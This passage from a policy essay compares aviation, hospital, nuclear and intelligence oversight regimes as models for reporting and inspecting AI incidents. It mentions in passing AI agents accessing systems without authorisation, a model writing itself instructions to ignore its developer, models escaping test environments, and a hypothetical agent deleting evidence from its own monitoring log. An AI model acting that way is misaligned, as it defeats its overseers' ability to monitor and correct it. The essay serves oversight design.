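E is the number of events, a is the share that people notice, and w is the share of noticed events that people choose to report. Suppose there are 1,000 events, people notice half, and they report a fifth of those, which makes 100 reports. Better training then cuts the events to 700, while a publicity campaign doubles the willingness to report. Reports rise to 140, even though flying has become safer.

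The real figures have the same ambiguity. Reports to NASA fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, mainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. By 2023 the number was back to 106,087, and AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA called the surge a sign of a healthy safety culture. NASA may be right, but an increase in dangerous events would have produced a similar curve. The ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, was more careful in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) about a fall in its own reports from 210 in January to 146 in June. It suggested seasonal effects, better compliance and better training as explanations, but added that members might just be reporting less.

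A count of reported incidents becomes informative when someone can separately estimate how many occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. A developer of AI agents could supply much of the information needed for such an estimate by stating how many agent sessions it ran, how many it searched and how it searched them. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a company that reports 50 incidents is more dangerous than one that reports five or just searched more thoroughly.

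NASA does not verify the reports either. Its analysts can judge whether a report is plausible and ask about gaps, but they do not check it against radar records. This matters little when a pilot admits to an honest mistake, since few people would invent one. A company describing its own failure has more reason to choose an explanation that makes it look better.

### Hospitals and privileged analysis

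A pilot's report rarely contains anything an airline would consider a trade secret. Hospitals are more like AI developers because they hold confidential records, face lawsuits, and both the hospital and the person reporting have something to lose by being candid.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals, doctors and other providers send safety information to patient safety organisations, which collect reports from several providers, look for patterns and send back advice. Most of these organisations are private, though health insurers may not run them, and they certify to the federal health department that they meet its criteria.

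The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes the reports, root-cause analyses and statements that a provider prepares for and sends to a patient safety organisation, and the organisation's own analysis. With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain this material by subpoena, use it as evidence in a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing, or get it through a freedom of information request. The protection applies in both state and federal courts, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material faces a civil fine.

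A patient who sues can still get the original medical record, the billing data and anything else the hospital kept for other purposes. The hospital cannot shield a document by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. A criminal court can obtain even the protected analysis if a judge first reads it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, and that this evidence is material and not reasonably available elsewhere.

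The boundary is less clear when a state requires hospitals to report some of the same events. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court refused to protect an incident report that state rules required, and the Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). A federal appeals court ruled more favorably for hospitals in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), holding that a document can qualify for protection even if the hospital also had another purpose for it. Any AI law that combines compulsory reports with protected voluntary ones would need to settle this question in its text, or developers will wait for the courts to settle it.

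Legal privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' analysis out of court, but the company usually loses that privilege if it shows the analysis to outsiders. The 2005 Act lets a hospital share its explanation with people who can learn from it and still keep it out of a lawsuit. Under a similar law, an AI developer could give the neutral body a frank account of why the monitoring failed and keep that account out of court, while the logs and instructions would remain available to a court. This protection would require a statute, because a contract among companies cannot stop a judge from ordering one of them to produce a document.

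Hospitals seem to find the arrangement worthwhile. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 80% of those thought its feedback had helped prevent further harm, though this second figure reflects only the hospitals' own opinions. The government struggled for years to build a national database from all the organisations' reports, partly because they did not have to use a common format. AI companies would face the same problem if each created its own incident form, and they would have far fewer reports to pool.

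### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In nuclear power, too, a warning from one plant did not reach the operators of another. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators made much the same mistake and part of the core melted.

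The companies that owned American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes staff borrowed from other companies. The team watches people work, reads internal records and scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The institute gives its findings to the owner and does not publish them. It also collects reports of unusual events from all the plants, works out which could happen elsewhere and sends the lessons to every member.

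A poor score can harm a plant's owner even when it is confidential. At an annual meeting, chief executives learn how their rivals' plants scored, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the scores when it sets premiums. The title of Joseph Rees's book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), comes from the owners' belief that an accident at any plant would damage all of them, so they could not safely ignore a careless competitor.

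Peer pressure has limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The institute's private warnings seem to have gained much of their force from the regulator's power to close the plant.

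One important advantage of INPO over ASRS for AI developers is that it doesn't try to hide from the other companies which one had the problem. It relies on their agreement about what they may do with the information, and on the damage a serious accident would do to all of them. It is doubtful that frontier developers feel as dependent on one another. Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so one company gained little from another's embarrassment, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff.

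### *Critical Mass* and what the public may request

INPO is a private organisation, so the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to request federal agencies' records, does not apply to its files. But INPO gave copies of its event reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on condition that the commission not release them without permission. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the commission for these reports.

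The commission relied on the Act's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information supplied from outside government. Under a test from a 1974 case, *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton*, such information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get similar information in future, or would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. A report about a faulty valve did not obviously meet either condition, since the commission could have demanded many of the facts anyway.

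In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the commission, seven to four. It kept the 1974 test for information the government compels people to provide, but adopted one that was easier to meet for information they volunteer. An agency could withhold a volunteered report if the supplier would not customarily release that kind of information to the public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in dissent that companies could make a category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom.

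The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a newspaper's request for data on food-stamp sales at individual shops. The court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Because compelled reports can now qualify just as easily as volunteered ones, the ruling largely removed the advantage that *Critical Mass* had given to volunteered reports.

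A 2016 amendment to the Act, however, allows an agency to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if a law forbids disclosure. *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a decision by another federal appeals court, held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests. Harm to the supplier therefore matters again, although the standard is lower than the one from 1974.

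An AI developer that shares an incident report with a federal agency would therefore have a good chance, but no guarantee, of keeping it from the public. It should first get a written assurance of privacy and be able to explain what commercial harm release would cause. Congress could protect such reports more firmly by specifically exempting them from disclosure, as it did for patient safety work product.

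### SAFE

On 4 August 2026, two and a half weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Its drafters belong to an industry coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, and include people from Nvidia, Red Hat, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. The exchange would collect reports in confidence, look for controls that keep failing and publish recommendations, possibly with reusable tests and detection rules. In early September, the Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the draft as a request for comments.

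Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of event that members would have to report, along with certain near misses:

- An AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would therefore have to report an event even if its model had believed that the target was a simulation. This makes the rule easier for outsiders to apply than the federal definition of a control incident, which depends on whether anyone instructed the action. But the draft's focus on security would leave out many incidents. OpenAI's model that wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developer did not break into any system, and a false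 tip typed into a public police form might not count as unauthorised access.

The deadlines are fairly short. Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and tell customers about any credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days and describe their repairs within 90 days. The 30-day report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a company reluctant to publish could cite any of the three to delay it.

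Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the programme follows NASA's model, and compared the harness, the software through which an agent uses its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. These comparisons confuse two parts of aviation safety. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works mainly from written report forms, which it later destroys. Accident investigators rely on flight recorders and have legal powers that NASA's analysts lack. SAFE asks members to preserve the evidence an investigator would want, including prompts, agent traces, permissions and credentials, but it offers no formal safe harbour, so these records could give anyone who later sued a member detailed evidence against it.

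The alliance hopes that cybersecurity's habit of sharing threat intelligence will make up for this. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia executive, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But the companies with the most to report had not joined. Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at the launch in July, and Cybersecurity Dive made the same point about OpenAI and Anthropic in August. Sharing threat intelligence also usually means describing what an attacker did, which is much less awkward for a company than describing what its own agent did.

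Accascina supports the idea of SAFE but objects that it has no neutral body equivalent to NASA. Participating organisations would run it, and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers". The draft calls for independent governance that no single vendor or part of the industry controls. That would help, but a body whose members include many of the likely reporters is not neutral in the way NASA is. Accascina also worries that members might treat embarrassment as a safety reason for not publishing, and proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with narrow, documented, time-limited exceptions. The company concerned could correct errors and point out dangers, but somebody else would decide whether to publish.

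### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Unlike SAFE, the Frontier Model Forum includes the main American developers. In March 2025, its member companies signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

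Like INPO's members, the recipients know one another and accept limits on what they may do with the information. The agreement lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including better monitoring, safety tests and incident plans. A company may use a rival's warning to repair its own safeguards, but not to make its model more attractive to customers. This limit would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned why a competitor's training run went wrong cannot forget it when working on the next product.

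The Forum reports that sharing in the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it does not state how many exchanges took place or give an example that an outsider could check. The agreement also concerns kinds of knowledge more than events, so a company could tell the others that agents can exploit a certain weakness without mentioning that its own agents had already done so. A company faces little risk if it withholds information, because the Forum does not inspect its members and no insurer uses its findings to set their premiums.

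The Forum's main legal worry is that sharing might itself trigger a duty to report to the government, which would make companies share less. This is a reasonable concern, but a blanket exemption would let a company avoid reporting an embarrassing fact by sharing it with competitors. Sharing should not change what a company must report. Aviation and medicine both keep existing duties in place: the FAA's circular states that filing with NASA does not remove any other duty to report, and hospitals still owe the state whatever reports it requires.

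### A federal hub and its safe harbour

The alternative is a public body. Wei and Heim list several American proposals, including bills in Congress to establish or explore voluntary reporting at NIST and a national advisory committee's recommendation for "adverse event reporting". Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company likely to have the same problem, because a trick that defeats one model often defeats others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a working demonstration of software for such reports.

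Outside researchers would be important users of such a centre, and they need protection from the companies rather than from the government. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* therefore asks developers to promise safe harbours to people who test their systems in good faith. Before reporting their own failures, developers would want immunity from regulators and plaintiffs, which they cannot grant themselves.

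Like NASA, NIST is a technical agency, and it does not fine AI companies. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls, so a developer whose incident file contained controlled technical data might hesitate to send it to an agency whose parent department could penalise it. More seriously, NIST can make promises only for itself. ASRS works because the FAA, which can punish pilots, gave up part of that power. AI developers answer to many authorities, including state attorneys general, foreign regulators and the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported in October 2026 that it opened its inquiry over possible breaches of consumer protection law. Reporting candidly to NIST would give a developer little protection if another agency could demand a copy of the report.

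Congress could bind the federal agencies and the state courts, as it did in 2005. The FAA's four conditions are a useful starting point, but they would need changes for companies:

| FAA condition | Problem for an AI developer | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | An agent's act may be unintended while the decision to weaken its safeguards was deliberate | Judge the decisions of staff, not the agent's behaviour |
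| No crime, accident or lack of competence | Agents may do things that would be crimes if a person did them | Exclude events that caused serious harm |
| No violation found in five years | A company running millions of agent sessions will soon fail this | Exclude repeats of a failure that the company claimed to have fixed |
| Report within ten days of when the person knew or should have known | "Should have known" is hard to judge without the company's logs | Keep it, and require regular searches of the logs |

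The last condition is worth keeping because the FAA counts the deadline from when the person should have noticed the problem, which removes the incentive not to look. Under the same rule, Anthropic could have lost its protection for the Philadelphia police tip if ten weeks was an unreasonably long time to leave those records unread.

Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, since the two goals call for opposite designs. A regulator needs names and evidence to punish anyone, and a body has to give up both if it wants people to talk. Wei and Heim suggest AI may need separate systems for the two goals. The US armed forces have long kept safety investigations apart from disciplinary ones for a similar reason.

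Replying to Accascina, a reader named Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of models escaping from their test environments. Flores added that controllers can see an aircraft without the pilot's help, whereas the public learned about most AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. The second objection is more serious. Immunity is valuable to a pilot because there is a real chance that somebody else saw the mistake. A company that expects no one to find out has less need of it, so the offer works best alongside inspections or log searches that make discovery more likely.

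### Anonymity among seven companies

NASA protects pilots largely by removing names, which works because there are so many pilots. Perhaps seven companies in the world train frontier models, depending on how "frontier" is defined. The table shows how many other members of a group would, on average, fit a report with the name removed. It assumes that each remaining detail applies to one member in ten and that the details are independent.

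| Size of group | After one detail | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 frontier developers | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 120 members of an exchange | 12 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 pilots | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

If a detail applies to one company in ten, the chance that it fits none of the six other frontier developers is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With two such details, the chance that no other developer fits both is 0.99⁶, or 94%. If each detail applies to half of all companies, the chance of identifying the firm is about 2% after one detail, 18% after two and 45% after three. One or two distinctive details, such as an unusual test or the month of a major release, can therefore identify the company, but one or two ordinary details usually do not.

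In some ways the arithmetic understates how easily readers could identify the company. They know which companies run the most aggressive tests and which have recently postponed a model. In a group of seven, six companies can truthfully tell a journalist that the incident was not theirs, which identifies the seventh even if it declines to comment. However, technical evidence does not always reveal who was responsible. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but could not tell at first whose agents had carried it out.

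SAFE's broad membership would help a bank or software company that only uses AI agents stay anonymous. It would help a frontier developer much less, because only a few of the 120 members could have filed a report that mentions an unreleased model or a training run.

One response is for the neutral body to publish a year later, after several new models and a change of test methods, when readers will find it harder to match the details to the company and the company will have less to lose. Other developers would go unwarned in the meantime, however, and because AI companies replace their models every few months, a year-old lesson may concern a system that nobody runs any more. Delay suits accounts of how staff handled an alarm better than accounts of how a particular model behaved, because staff practices change slowly.

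The neutral body could also pool similar reports and publish only when several companies have had the same problem. Suppose the seven developers together have one such incident each month, and each is equally likely to be the source. The wait for reports from three different companies would average 1 + 7/6 + 7/5, or about 3.6 months. For five companies it would be about 7.7 months. Pooling hides the companies quite well, but it removes the sequence of decisions, which readers learn most from. It also doesn't work for a failure that has happened only once, and the worst failures may well be of that kind.

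The third option is to report the failed safeguard without describing the event. In the invented case of the agent that ordered spare parts, the notice could read: "An agent with permission to write to its monitoring log can delete evidence of its own actions. Keep a copy where the agent cannot reach it." Other developers could act on this the same day, and it mentions no air force, contract or supplier. This is probably the most useful of the three options for secret incidents, and it needs no delay. It doesn't work when the safeguard is itself a trade secret, and the notice needs to be distributed carefully when other companies have not yet closed the same gap.

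Such a notice also omits nearly all the evidence. Readers cannot tell whether the problem caused forty false orders or was only raised in a meeting, so they don't know how urgently to act. A company could also keep issuing sensible advice while concealing something serious. The neutral body could partly make up for this by certifying that a real incident prompted the notice and stating how severe it was. To do that honestly, its staff would have to see the logs, and in the case of the air force's agent they would also need security clearances.

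## Cleared inspectors in nuclear, chemical and intelligence oversight

A cleared inspector is an official or appointed expert who holds a security clearance and has a legal right to examine secret evidence. The United States has used cleared inspectors for decades to check its nuclear weapons plants and intelligence agencies. International inspectors usually hold no clearance from the country they visit, so arms control treaties let the host conceal some things under rules set by the treaty.

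### How a person comes to see secret evidence

To read the log of the air force's ordering agent, an inspector would need a security clearance, a need to know, an approved place to read it, and a right of access that the air force could not refuse.

An agency has to sponsor an inspector for a clearance, because individuals can't apply on their own. The candidate lists relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the candidate, and an official then decides whether the risk is acceptable. A Top Secret clearance can take many months. Only citizens qualify, with narrow exceptions. The US Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and left the decision largely to the executive branch.

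Need to know is a separate decision from clearance and applies to particular information. Someone with a Top Secret clearance whose work doesn't involve the parts contract may not read its logs. The person who holds the information usually makes this decision, which is a problem if that person is also under investigation.

The inspector must read the log in a room and on a computer that the government has approved, and any notes normally stay in the room. A private organisation that wants to keep classified files needs a facility clearance. It too must find a sponsor, and officials check whether foreigners own, control or influence it. A small research group with foreign trustees or donors might struggle to pass this check.

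Under these conditions, the air force may lawfully show the inspector the log, but it doesn't have to. The inspector needs a statute or a contract to require it. One of the strongest statutory rights of access in American law belongs to a small agency that oversees nuclear weapons plants.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Energy Department owns the sites where contractors make, store and dismantle American nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) says that the government shielded this work from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximise production, and that workers and neighbouring communities suffered serious harm. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, after reckless operations came to light.

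The U.S. Code's *Establishment* section makes the Board an independent body within the executive branch, with five members from civilian life. The Board may employ the equivalent of up to 130 full-time staff to cover facilities at ten sites. Under the U.S. Code, it may review safety standards and the designs of new plants, investigate accidents and worrying practices, station inspectors at the sites and issue subpoenas. It can also impose binding reporting requirements on the Secretary of Energy, even when the answers are classified. It does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves, but it may see weapons information it needs for its other work.

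The Board cannot order the department to repair anything or stop work. It can only make recommendations, which follow a procedure set by law:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It sends the final recommendation, publishes it and invites the public to comment.
3. The Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part, within 45 days, or 90 with an extension, and publishes the response.
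4. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board reaffirms or revises it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to six congressional committees.
5. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to write a plan and normally a year to carry it out.

If the Board believes a threat is imminent or severe, it takes the matter to the President, who decides. The duty to publish does not cover classified information, so the Board withholds that information and releases the rest.

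A Secretary who rejects safety advice therefore has to do so in public and give reasons. The Board can also keep pressing the department after a rejection. When the department rejected the Board's 2019 recommendation on tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the Board required annual reports on the department's own safety improvements there.

The Board can also publish useful findings about very secret work. Workers at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where contractors assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, made allegations about quality checks on components that keep the explosives safe. After investigating, the Board identified 19 opportunities for improvement in October 2025 and posted a public version of its report. Few outsiders could have examined the allegations themselves, but the public report lets anyone ask what the department did about them. The department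 owed the Board a response by 15 April 2026 and missed the deadline.

### Who decides what the inspector needs to see

For most of three decades, the department and its contractors gave the Board's staff what they asked for. In May 2018, the department changed the rules with Order 140.1. Officials said the previous manual was outdated and had not clearly distinguished the department, which owns and regulates the plants, from its outside advisers.

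DNFSB (2018) objected that the order excluded facilities in the lower hazard categories and defined public health to cover only people outside the site, which left out workers. At a hearing that August, covered by Insurance Journal (2018), staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information about a worker's complaint and about safety problems at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. Department officials denied changing their approach to safety.

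Congress sided with the Board in December 2019. It changed the Board's right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of a facility's hazard category, and added the protection of workers to its mission. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* now lets the Secretary deny information only to a person who lacks a clearance or does not need the information for their duties. Twice a year, the Board and the Secretary must each send Congress a list of the written requests that the Secretary denied.

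The department replaced the order in June 2020. That October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Safety* (2020) that the old order had restricted access in ways the law did not allow, even before the amendment. GAO also warned that the department might still read the grounds for denial too broadly, and recommended a written agreement between the department and the Board. They signed one in February 2022, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. DOE's *Supplementary Agreement for MOU* (2022) added that the Board's resident inspectors would have access equivalent to that of site employees.

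That settled the matter for about three years. DNFSB (2025) reported no denials in the first half of 2025. In January, DNFSB (2026) again reported no formal denials but complained of delays. On 10 March 2026, two senior Energy Department officials told field offices not to give the Board draft standards or internal deliberations. If staff thought a request might exceed the Board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

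The department's case has some merit, because its sites contain buildings that are neither nuclear nor military, over which the Board has no jurisdiction, and an adviser's requests can grow until they interfere with the work. But the statute requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", and Congress passed the 2019 amendments after the department had made much the same argument. In its letter of 29 April, DNFSB (2026) pointed out that the law forbids the Board to publish deliberative information, which would make no sense if the Board could not receive any.

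By 10 July, DNFSB (2026) had listed eight explicit denials of access in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. The department had removed Board staff from a regular safety call, withheld schedules of hazardous experiments, and blacked out the parts of Nevada site reports that it considered outside the Board's remit. It also paused support for a review of the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current, while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction.

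The department mostly justified its refusals by arguing that the material was internal, unfinished or irrelevant to the Board's job, and a clearance does not overcome those objections. None of the recorded reasons was that the Board's staff lacked clearances.

The Board also has only one member, Patricia Lee, and according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), it cannot issue formal recommendations without a quorum. Some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering the Board's requests, though Lee argued in an April letter that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. The Board could in principle subpoena the department, but one executive agency rarely takes another to court. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reports that the Board has stopped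 posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the department on a review of sensitive content. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on 23 November that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

Congress wrote a strong right of access and strengthened it when the department challenged it, but still could not guarantee access. The list of denials has worked better. The public knows the details of the dispute because the Board had to report it, and the list reveals almost nothing secret.

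### Inspectors general and intelligence committees

An inspector general works inside a department but reports to both Congress and the department's head. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to their department's records and requires public summaries of their work. For example, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) reports 27 audits and inspections completed in six months. In several security departments, including Defense, the head may stop an inquiry to protect national security but must then explain the decision to Congress.

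Congress can also ask an inspector general to investigate. On 20 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the Energy Department's acting inspector general about Project Velocity, which had revised 46 of the department's directives and cancelled four. The signatories fear that the changes eliminate standardised reporting of accidents and injuries, while the department says they shift its focus from following procedures to accountability for performance. The department had a permanent inspector general until January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

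The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies from outside the executive branch. By law, the agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant intelligence failures. Members of Congress don't need a security clearance because they are elected, but their staff do.

The Senate committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, begun in 2009, is probably the best-documented case of obstructed access. The CIA insisted that committee staff read its records in a building it had leased, on computers it had supplied. It eventually made more than six million pages available, but in 2010 CIA personnel removed about 900 documents or pages that staff had already been able to see. The agency also withheld more than 9,000 documents while the White House considered claiming executive privilege, which it never formally did. In 2014,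 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's side of the computer system. A CIA review board later recommended no discipline.

The committee's finished study was about 6,700 pages long. In December 2014, after months of argument over redactions, the committee published a summary of roughly 500 pages. The full study remains classified, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it belongs to Congress, so the public cannot obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Senate can vote under its own rules to release classified information over a president's objection, but it appears never to have done so.

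The CIA and the committee's Republican minority disputed important conclusions. Readers without clearances had to choose between conflicting accounts from groups that could examine the same documents. Still, the summary contained far more detail than the CIA would have volunteered. The committee could describe the obstruction because its members had their own platform and the CIA could not remove them from their posts.

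### Managed access

Two treaty systems use managed access, a set of inspection rules that let a host shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspector's question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets one member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from the same year, gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work in countries that adopt the protocol.

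| | Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | IAEA Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the host may protect | National security and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons | Information that would help others build weapons, commercial secrets, safety and physical security |
| How | Remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical tests, admit only some inspectors | Arrangements that the host and the agency agree |
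| What the inspector may insist on | The greatest access possible, and every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion some other way | Whatever is necessary for credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear material or activity is present |
| Timing | Access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country | Usually 24 hours' notice, or two hours for some visits |
| Who settles disputes | The team and host negotiate on the spot; the Executive Council, made up of member states, reviews the result | The agency's Board of Governors, which can go to the UN Security Council; arbitrators for some disputes |

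If inspectors find a covered machine in a chemical factory, they cannot remove the cover. The host must try to show that the machine is unrelated to the suspicion, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting one inspector look from the doorway. If the host refuses, the team records how much access it received, and the member states draw their own conclusions, with no neutral party to inspect the machine and settle the dispute.

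The Convention also lets a host limit a chemical test to checking for listed weapons chemicals or the substances they break down into, so the inspector learns whether these are present without learning the recipe for a commercial product.

Inspectors may also use random selection, choosing which buildings to enter. If one of 20 buildings hides something and they enter five, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If four do, the chance of entering at least one of them is 72%. The host protects most of its secrets but doesn't know in advance which ones it will have to expose.

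No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so experience with the rules for these inspections comes mainly from practice exercises. The IAEA has more experience with uncooperative states. It had been asking for access to Iran's Parchin military site for more than three years when, in 2015, Iran let its own technicians take samples there while the agency monitored them. Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol at the time. The IAEA concluded that Iran's activities at the site since the first request had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

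The most secret sites may be exempt from inspection altogether. The United States' Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance, so international inspectors cannot use managed access to enter American weapons laboratories.

### Why believe a cleared inspector?

When an inspector announces a conclusion about evidence that nobody else may see, the case for believing it has four premises:

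1. The inspector saw all the relevant evidence.
2. The inspector was competent to understand it.
3. The inspector was independent of the people under inspection.
4. The inspector was free to publish the conclusion, including an unwelcome one.

Full access is the hardest premise to establish because inspectors cannot list records nobody has told them about. They can still compare records that should agree, as METR did with OpenAI's transcripts. They can also keep staff on site to watch for unusual activity and publish every refusal of access. These methods make concealment riskier, but they work best for an established inspector. The Board knew which Nevada reports had stopped arriving because it had received them for years. A new AI inspectorate would lack this history, so it would need an inventory of the developer's logs before it could notice a gap.

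Secrecy can also undermine the competence of even experts, because few people can correct their mistakes. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists disagreed, and they were right. The public version of the assessment mentioned that some specialists disagreed, but not that they were the government's main experts on the subject. Public statements should therefore include dissents and the dissenters' expertise, and a second cleared team should check important conclusions before seeing the first team's answer. This costs more, but it addresses most of the objection.

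One reason to doubt the inspectors' independence is that the Secretary of Energy grants the clearances that the Board's staff need to inspect the Secretary's own department. Another is that presidents nominate the Board's members and can remove inspectors general. Inspectors also answer to Congress, which controls their budget, can expose interference, and helped the Board in 2019. But a president can leave seats empty without dismissing anyone, and formal independence is of little use to a board with one member. A better design would let someone outside the inspected department grant the clearances and fill any seat left vacant for, say, six months.

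An inspector is not truly free to publish if the inspected agency also decides what is classified. Even with the ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment, the inspector may have to argue for months over each paragraph. Agreeing on the form of the public conclusion before the inspection begins would help. The inspector could promise to answer each of the four claims in an incident report with "confirmed", "contradicted" or "could not determine", and to state whether anyone had refused access. The agency would then find it hard to argue that the answer was secret, because it had already agreed to the publication of any of the three. Sometimes even the programme's existence is secret, and then the inspector can report only to officials or a committee.

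If any premise is weak, a clean report becomes much less reassuring. Let a be the chance that an inspector with this access would see the evidence of a real problem, c the chance of recognising it, i the chance of being willing to report it, and f the chance of being allowed to publish. The chance that a real problem would become public is

q = a × c × i × f

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious problem before the inspection, and that inspectors detect such a problem with probability q and never raise false alarms. After a clean report, the chance of a serious problem is 0.3(1 − q) / [0.3(1 − q) + 0.7].

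| Case | q | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| All four at 0.99 | 0.96 | 2% |
| All four at 0.9 | 0.66 | 13% |
| Access falls to 0.3, the rest at 0.9 | 0.22 | 25% |
| No freedom to publish bad news | 0 | 30% |

Even an inspector who scores 0.9 on everything leaves a chance of about one in eight that something is wrong. An inspector who may publish only good news gives readers no useful evidence. Readers can accept critical findings with less trust in the inspector, who usually has more to lose than to gain by inventing a fault. They should still check whether the inspector's agency is asking for a larger budget, which could be a motive to invent one.

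### What carries over to AI

An AI inspectorate could copy the Board's list of denials almost unchanged. It could publish how many requests a developer or agency had refused, the reasons given and how long each request had been outstanding, without releasing logs or model details. Publishing recommendations with the classified parts withheld would also work well, since advice such as moving a log out of an agent's reach need not reveal the incident that prompted it.

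The right of access would need more work. The Board's statute binds the Energy Department directly, but contractors only as far as their contracts provide or they consent. A military customer would therefore have to write inspection rights into its contract with an AI developer before an incident occurred. Many of the known incidents happened during companies' own tests, outside any government contract, so inspectors would need a new statute to investigate them.

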